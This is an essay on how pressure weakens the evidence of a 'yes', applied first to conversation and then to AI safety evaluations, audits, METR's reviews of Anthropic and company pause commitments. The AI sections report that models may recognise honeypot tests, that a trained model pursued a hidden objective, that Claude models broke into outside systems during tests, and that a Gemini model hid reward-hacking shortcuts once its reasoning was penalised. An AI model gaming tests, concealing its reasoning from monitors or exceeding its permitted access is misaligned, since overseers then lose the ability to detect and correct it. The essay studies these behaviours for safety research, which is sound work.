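The commenter who described the moving truck also applied the advice to arguments. People who want to show someone he is wrong often do better to drop that goal and ask, with real curiosity, where they might be wrong themselves. The other person is then more willing to share his actual objections, and may notice for himself that his views are inconsistent.

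### Speaking under pressure

Nobody can remove every pressure from a conversation, and Demski warns in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* against concluding that people under pressure can't credibly say anything. He used to shut down whenever he noticed an incentive that might make his words suspect. He now thinks he would have done better to either tell the truth or say what people expected.

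One incentive rarely determines what a person says, and listeners are usually right to trust a speaker's honesty at least a little. In Charlie's case, for instance, if pressure led half of unwilling people to say yes, rather than 90%, a yes would still raise Bob's confidence from 70% to 82%.

Demski's remedy is to name the pressure, for example by admitting that you are having trouble speaking because you worry what the listener will think. Someone giving in to an incentive is unlikely to say this, so saying it is some evidence of sincerity. It may also lead the two people to fix the incentive together. A speaker who can't explain the problem can still say that something is going on. When Demski suspects that social pressure is distorting one of his own beliefs, the same method lets him note the possibility and move on instead of spiralling into self-analysis.

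He has low confidence in all this and says an expert might have given very different advice. The remedy also depends on insincere people not copying it. If everyone began awkward conversations by confessing to feeling pressure, listeners would soon learn as little about a speaker's sincerity from the confession as they do from the word "honestly".

### Pressure that people choose

The commenter who imagined Bob hiring a salesman thought pressure could be legitimate if it came at the right time. Bob and Charlie would start in a "space for freedom", where both can consider other options and walk away. Once Bob's only remaining doubt is whether Charlie can sell, they would move to a "space for commitment", where Charlie presses Bob as hard as he would press a customer. If Charlie succeeds, Bob gets a result he already wanted when he was free to refuse.

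This is a reasonable account of how someone can agree to be pressured, but it depends on that person having been free to refuse earlier. Bob's final yes shows that Charlie is persuasive, but it is little evidence of whether Bob wants him for any other reason, so Bob has to settle those other questions first. The commenter recognized the danger that people may be unable to coordinate this carefully, especially in romance, and that one may apply pressure while the other still has serious reservations. Making everything explicit would prevent this, but the two people could then no longer test their skill at reading subtle signals, as they were trying to do. The commenter called the whole argument "a wild theory off the top of my head".

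Jill chose a different kind of pressure by making herself face every possible no. Her parable is a response to the view that anyone who can't withstand a no hasn't earned the yes and shouldn't ask. Her eventual decision to stop lets her judge the policy honestly, since she can now compare life with and without it and take it up again if she misses it. The decision doesn't show that the policy was bad.

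### "Yes, and" in discussion

Zack M. Davis argued in his October 2025 post that whole conversations can make it hard to say no. In improvisational theatre, where actors make up a scene as they go along, anything an actor says that establishes a fact about the scene is an offer. The other actors are supposed to accept it ("yes") and add something of their own ("and"). Refusing an offer is called blocking. If one actor tells "Agent Stone" to surrender or he will shoot the hostages, the other may reply that a double agent has stolen his bullets, but replying that there are no hostages would be blocking.

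Agent Stone can therefore resist the villain, as long as the actor playing her accepts the scene. Davis sees the same pattern in discussions whose members try to build on each other's contributions. They can politely disagree in part, because that fits the scene of reasonable people talking cooperatively. They can't flatly say that a claim is wrong, or keep saying that they don't understand it until someone makes it clear. Each comment may look constructive, but unchallenged errors and confusions pile up. This is no problem in comedy, where much of the fun is watching the actors keep an absurd scene going.

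Under such norms, an author also can't learn much from a friendly reception. *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, a May 2026 post that reuses Davis's line, favors comments that illuminate a post's ideas, but accepts that honest commenters will sometimes find nothing illuminating in the post. It says the only remedy is to write something better.

One reader of Davis's post replied that the best norm depends on how common good ideas are. Accepting every offer is an efficient way to find good ideas when they are plentiful, as in comedy, but when they are rare it makes sense to discard bad ones early. Even mathematicians often benefit from brainstorming first to get a sense of the possibilities, and criticising the resulting ideas in one batch can take less effort than stopping at each one. The group can then brainstorm again on the ideas that survive and write up the solution rigorously.

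Another reader thought people should first find what they agree on, because a "no, because" is more useful once they share some assumptions. Both replies are compatible with Davis's argument if the criticism does come later. During a brainstorm, everyone knows that a "yes, and" is not an endorsement. Problems arise if the group never criticizes the ideas, or if someone later cites an idea's warm reception as a reason to believe it.

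## AI tests, company decisions and models' own reports

An AI company that tests a new model usually hopes to find nothing wrong with it. Garrabrant's principle applies to a clean result because that is the "yes" the company wants. Most of the evaluators and companies working on this problem reached the principle independently, but two LessWrong writers, Raymond Arnold and Raymond Douglas, cite Garrabrant when writing about AI companies.

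### What a clean result is worth

The detection rate of a test is the share of real flaws that it finds. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of a serious flaw and the test never gives a false alarm. If d is the detection rate, then

P(flaw | clean result) = 0.2 × (1 − d) ÷ (0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8)

If the test's detection rate is 10%, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to 18%. At a detection rate of 50% the chance falls to 11%, and at 90% it falls to 2.4%. The likelihood ratio in favour of a sound model at the 10% rate is 1.1, the same as for a yes from the colleague who found it awkward to refuse.

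A second test helps only if it can catch flaws that the first one misses. Two independent tests that each find half of all flaws would together find three quarters of them, and two clean results would lower the chance of a flaw to 5.9%. If both tests miss the same half, the chance stays at 11%.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, make the same point without citing Garrabrant. A model that completes a task has the ability to do it, but a model that fails may only have lacked the right tools or instructions. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software vulnerabilities of a certain kind. When other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

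They are just as doubtful about honeypots, tests that give a model a chance to do harm while apparently unobserved. Bad behaviour in a honeypot reveals a problem, but good behaviour may only mean that the model recognised the test. A clean result would be good evidence of safety if the honeypot had a high detection rate, but the result alone doesn't show what that rate was. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a similar doubt about the alignment scores that companies publish, since training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

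### Planted flaws

Evaluators can estimate how often testers find flaws by planting some themselves. One team trains a model to have a specific flaw, and other teams look for it without knowing what it is. An editor could test proofreaders the same way by adding errors to a manuscript and counting how many they catch.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran such an audit in 2025 on a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of four teams found the objective. The team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. The result is encouraging, but four attempts at one flaw are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. The estimate applies to natural flaws only if they are about as hard to find as the planted one.

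Real incidents can serve the same purpose. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts but had overlooked another set of transcripts of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

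Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found all four known incidents and no others as bad or worse. Finding the known incidents is a useful check, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would have found all four 6% of the time. But the four came from tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

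### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In March 2026 it examined the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage (METR, 2026). METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about detecting misbehaviour, because Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed some minor cases. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without incident.

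Those weeks are evidence only to the extent that someone would have noticed an incident. The fourth break-in involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until after the July disclosure. It happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement about public use, but it shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed for months.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering its newer models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of it, notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and that its best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, with models now scoring near the top. Such tests can no longer give reassurance, because a dangerous model and a merely capable one would get the same score.

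Anthropic's case rests on more than clean tests. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the company claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. One limitation listed in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. So METR agreed with the conclusion but put little weight on the clean results,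 and it might not agree about a more capable model that passed the same tests.

METR's yes would mean little if Anthropic could suppress a no. For the October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. The published text includes criticism, which suggests that Anthropic was not using its veto to block bad news, at least of this severity.

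The terms have since changed. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analyses, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR was able to publish this partial no.

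Anthropic could still redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could freely share its main conclusions, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Unlike Harry, who read only the published studies and had no such list, METR's readers know roughly what is missing, although they must trust METR about what the missing evidence showed.

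### Penalties on a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. One common sign is a shortcut that earns a good grade without doing the task as intended. This test works only as long as the model keeps mentioning its shortcuts in its reasoning.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have seen a large improvement, but much of the drop came from the test detecting a smaller share of shortcuts.

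People who ask for an honest opinion and then punish anything except praise get a similar result. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Anthropic has made the same mistake. Its August report disclosed that grading had put pressure on its models' reasoning, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this disclosure in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

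### Pausing as a live option

Finding a flaw protects nobody if the company releases the model anyway. Suppose tests find 90% of serious flaws, but the company stops only half of the models in which they find one. The company then stops only 45% of seriously flawed models, so an outsider who knows only that it released a model should put the chance of a serious flaw at 12%. If the company stopped every model in which tests found a serious flaw, that chance would be 2.4%.

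Arnold (2023), who works on LessWrong, applies this argument to organisations in *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*. He considers a plan in which a company uses weak AI to learn how to align stronger AI, building more powerful systems step by step. At each step, he argues, someone must ask whether the next system is safe to run, and an indefinite pause must be "a real, live possibility". Without that, he thinks the plan amounts to building a powerful AI and causing a catastrophe. He lists Garrabrant's parables as related reading and says they bear on whether AI companies should trust their own process for deciding if a project is too dangerous.

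Much of Arnold's post is about why a pause is hard even for managers who sincerely want the option. Projects have inertia, and managers find it hard to think while their staff wait for instructions. Employees who don't know what they would do during a pause may fear for their jobs and push against it. Researchers who disagree can leave and continue the work at a less careful company. Arnold therefore wants companies to have a concrete plan for stopping that their staff understand and support. He admits he can't argue persuasively for how high a priority this should be, and relies on his experience from a decade of trying to change the culture of groups.

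Engineers in older industries call the same failure "paper safety". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn that it can become a mere rubber stamp for a decision. They fear that AI companies may let this happen by writing the case only after building the model. Aircraft makers, by contrast, reduce risk through choices made throughout the design, with testing as only one step. The argument resembles Arnold's, but it comes from safety engineering, not from Garrabrant.

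Anthropic once had a written commitment of the kind Arnold wanted. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more powerful models, included unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. The third version dropped them in February 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers an October exchange in which Nathan Calvin criticized the company for dropping them, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied.

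Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also described a broader strategy, a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a company can build AI responsibly and so raises standards across the industry. He believes this works much better if Anthropic is at the frontier, which gives the company a reason not to stop while others continue. He cited evidence that Anthropic still makes costly choices, including its strict biological safeguards and the delay of its model Mythos.

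Anthropic could still pause after dropping the commitment. Cotra reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said they had slowed part of their training to improve safety after the 2026 incidents. The old commitment had not guaranteed a pause, because Anthropic was able to rewrite it.

Outsiders can now infer less from Anthropic's decision to continue. Under the old policy, continuing implied that the company thought it had met its own conditions, unless it was breaking its word. Under the new one, it may continue without meeting them, for reasons it considers good. Its risk reports now have to provide the assurance that the decision used to provide, and METR found the August report's evidence on misalignment inadequate for that.

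### The silence of OpenAI's former employees

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a LessWrong post that does not mention Garrabrant, describes an agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign from at least 2017. Signers promised never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. The agreement also forbade signers to reveal that it existed, so outsiders could easily take their silence to mean that they had no serious criticisms.

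For example, suppose half of those who leave have a serious criticism, and 40% of those critics would voice it if they were free to. If someone who is free to speak stays silent, the chance that she has a serious criticism falls from 50% to 38%. If the agreement leaves only 2% of them willing to speak, silence lowers the chance only to 49.5%. An outsider who doesn't know about the agreement will estimate 38% when the correct figure is 49.5%.

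After the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on the agreements in 2024, OpenAI emailed some former employees to release them. Some emails said that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement. At least one released its recipient only from the promises not to criticise the company or solicit its staff or business. That recipient noticed that he still could not mention the agreement, and had to ask for permission to do so. The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom five had publicly reported being released.

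The post therefore invited former employees to say so if they were free to speak. As more of them did, the silence of the others would become more noticeable. The idea comes from the warrant canary, a company's public statement that it has never received a secret demand for its users' data. The company can remove the statement if it receives such a demand.

A release from the agreement removes only one reason for silence. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, had signed it, but she doubted that it covered reasonable criticism and did not recall worrying about money. She thought that confidentiality rules, companies' informal power over colleagues and collaborators, and researchers' wish to appear neutral held back more criticism than the agreement did.

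Barnes supported an idea from the researcher Paul Christiano that would make dissent easier. A company would mark certain public statements, and employees could anonymously attach caveats or contradictions that anyone could see. She thought a promise to pause at a certain level of capability would be an excellent statement to mark. If employees trusted the anonymity, an unchallenged promise would be some evidence that they believed it.

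### Claude's endorsement of its constitution

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values and behaviour the company hopes the model will have. Douglas (2026) links to Garrabrant's parables in *The Machines Lack Honour*, an essay that criticises this approach. He borrows a story from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek in which a strict father tells his child to visit grandma because it is a duty, while a permissive parent says the child should come only if he wants to, and then asks whether he doesn't love his grandma. Both children have to go, but the strict father's child can say he isn't enjoying it, whereas the permissive parent's child also has to want to go.

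Douglas thinks Anthropic resembles the permissive parent. The company wants Claude to avoid unethical actions because the model "has internalized good values", and not merely because the company approves. Douglas objects mainly that this way of shaping a model's values hides who has the power and makes some answers unavailable, rather than to shaping values at all. He wonders what would happen if Claude announced that it would no longer help to plan military raids. He would rather Claude be honestly sad than dishonestly happy.

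Anthropic accepts part of this criticism in the constitution. Because training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, Anthropic does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. Anthropic also says it wants to know where Claude disagrees. According to Douglas, the company's promises include explaining its reasoning, giving Claude ways to disagree and asking for Claude's feedback. Claude may refuse to take part in something as a conscientious objector, but may not resist oversight. The August risk report includes Claude's review of the assessment.

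These channels could be useful even if Claude nearly always agrees. As with the awkward colleague, Anthropic would learn most from the rare objections, provided that training had not produced the objections too. Douglas says Claude's reports of being happy tend to come with "just a tinge of concern". If Claude would express the same mild concern about any constitution, the concern is no more informative than the happiness.

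Charlie was willing or unwilling before Bob asked him, and fear affected only his answer. In Claude's case, training may create the willingness itself. One reader of Douglas's essay remarked that anyone who can align an AI's feelings can make it happy with whatever they like. Claude's endorsement could then be sincere without being evidence of whether the constitution is good. Making it safer for Claude to object would help if the model were hiding its disagreement, but not if training had removed it.

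Douglas is not satisfied with channels for disagreement. He thinks a company's main obligation to a model is to be good, and that a company not ethical enough to deserve an obedient AI should perhaps not build one. Several readers asked how anyone would decide which institutions deserve such obedience, and he admitted he had more questions than answers. Another reader suggested letting a model say that it is complying out of duty but does not endorse what it is doing. The model could then disagree without disobeying, and its developers would have less reason to mistake its obedience for agreement.
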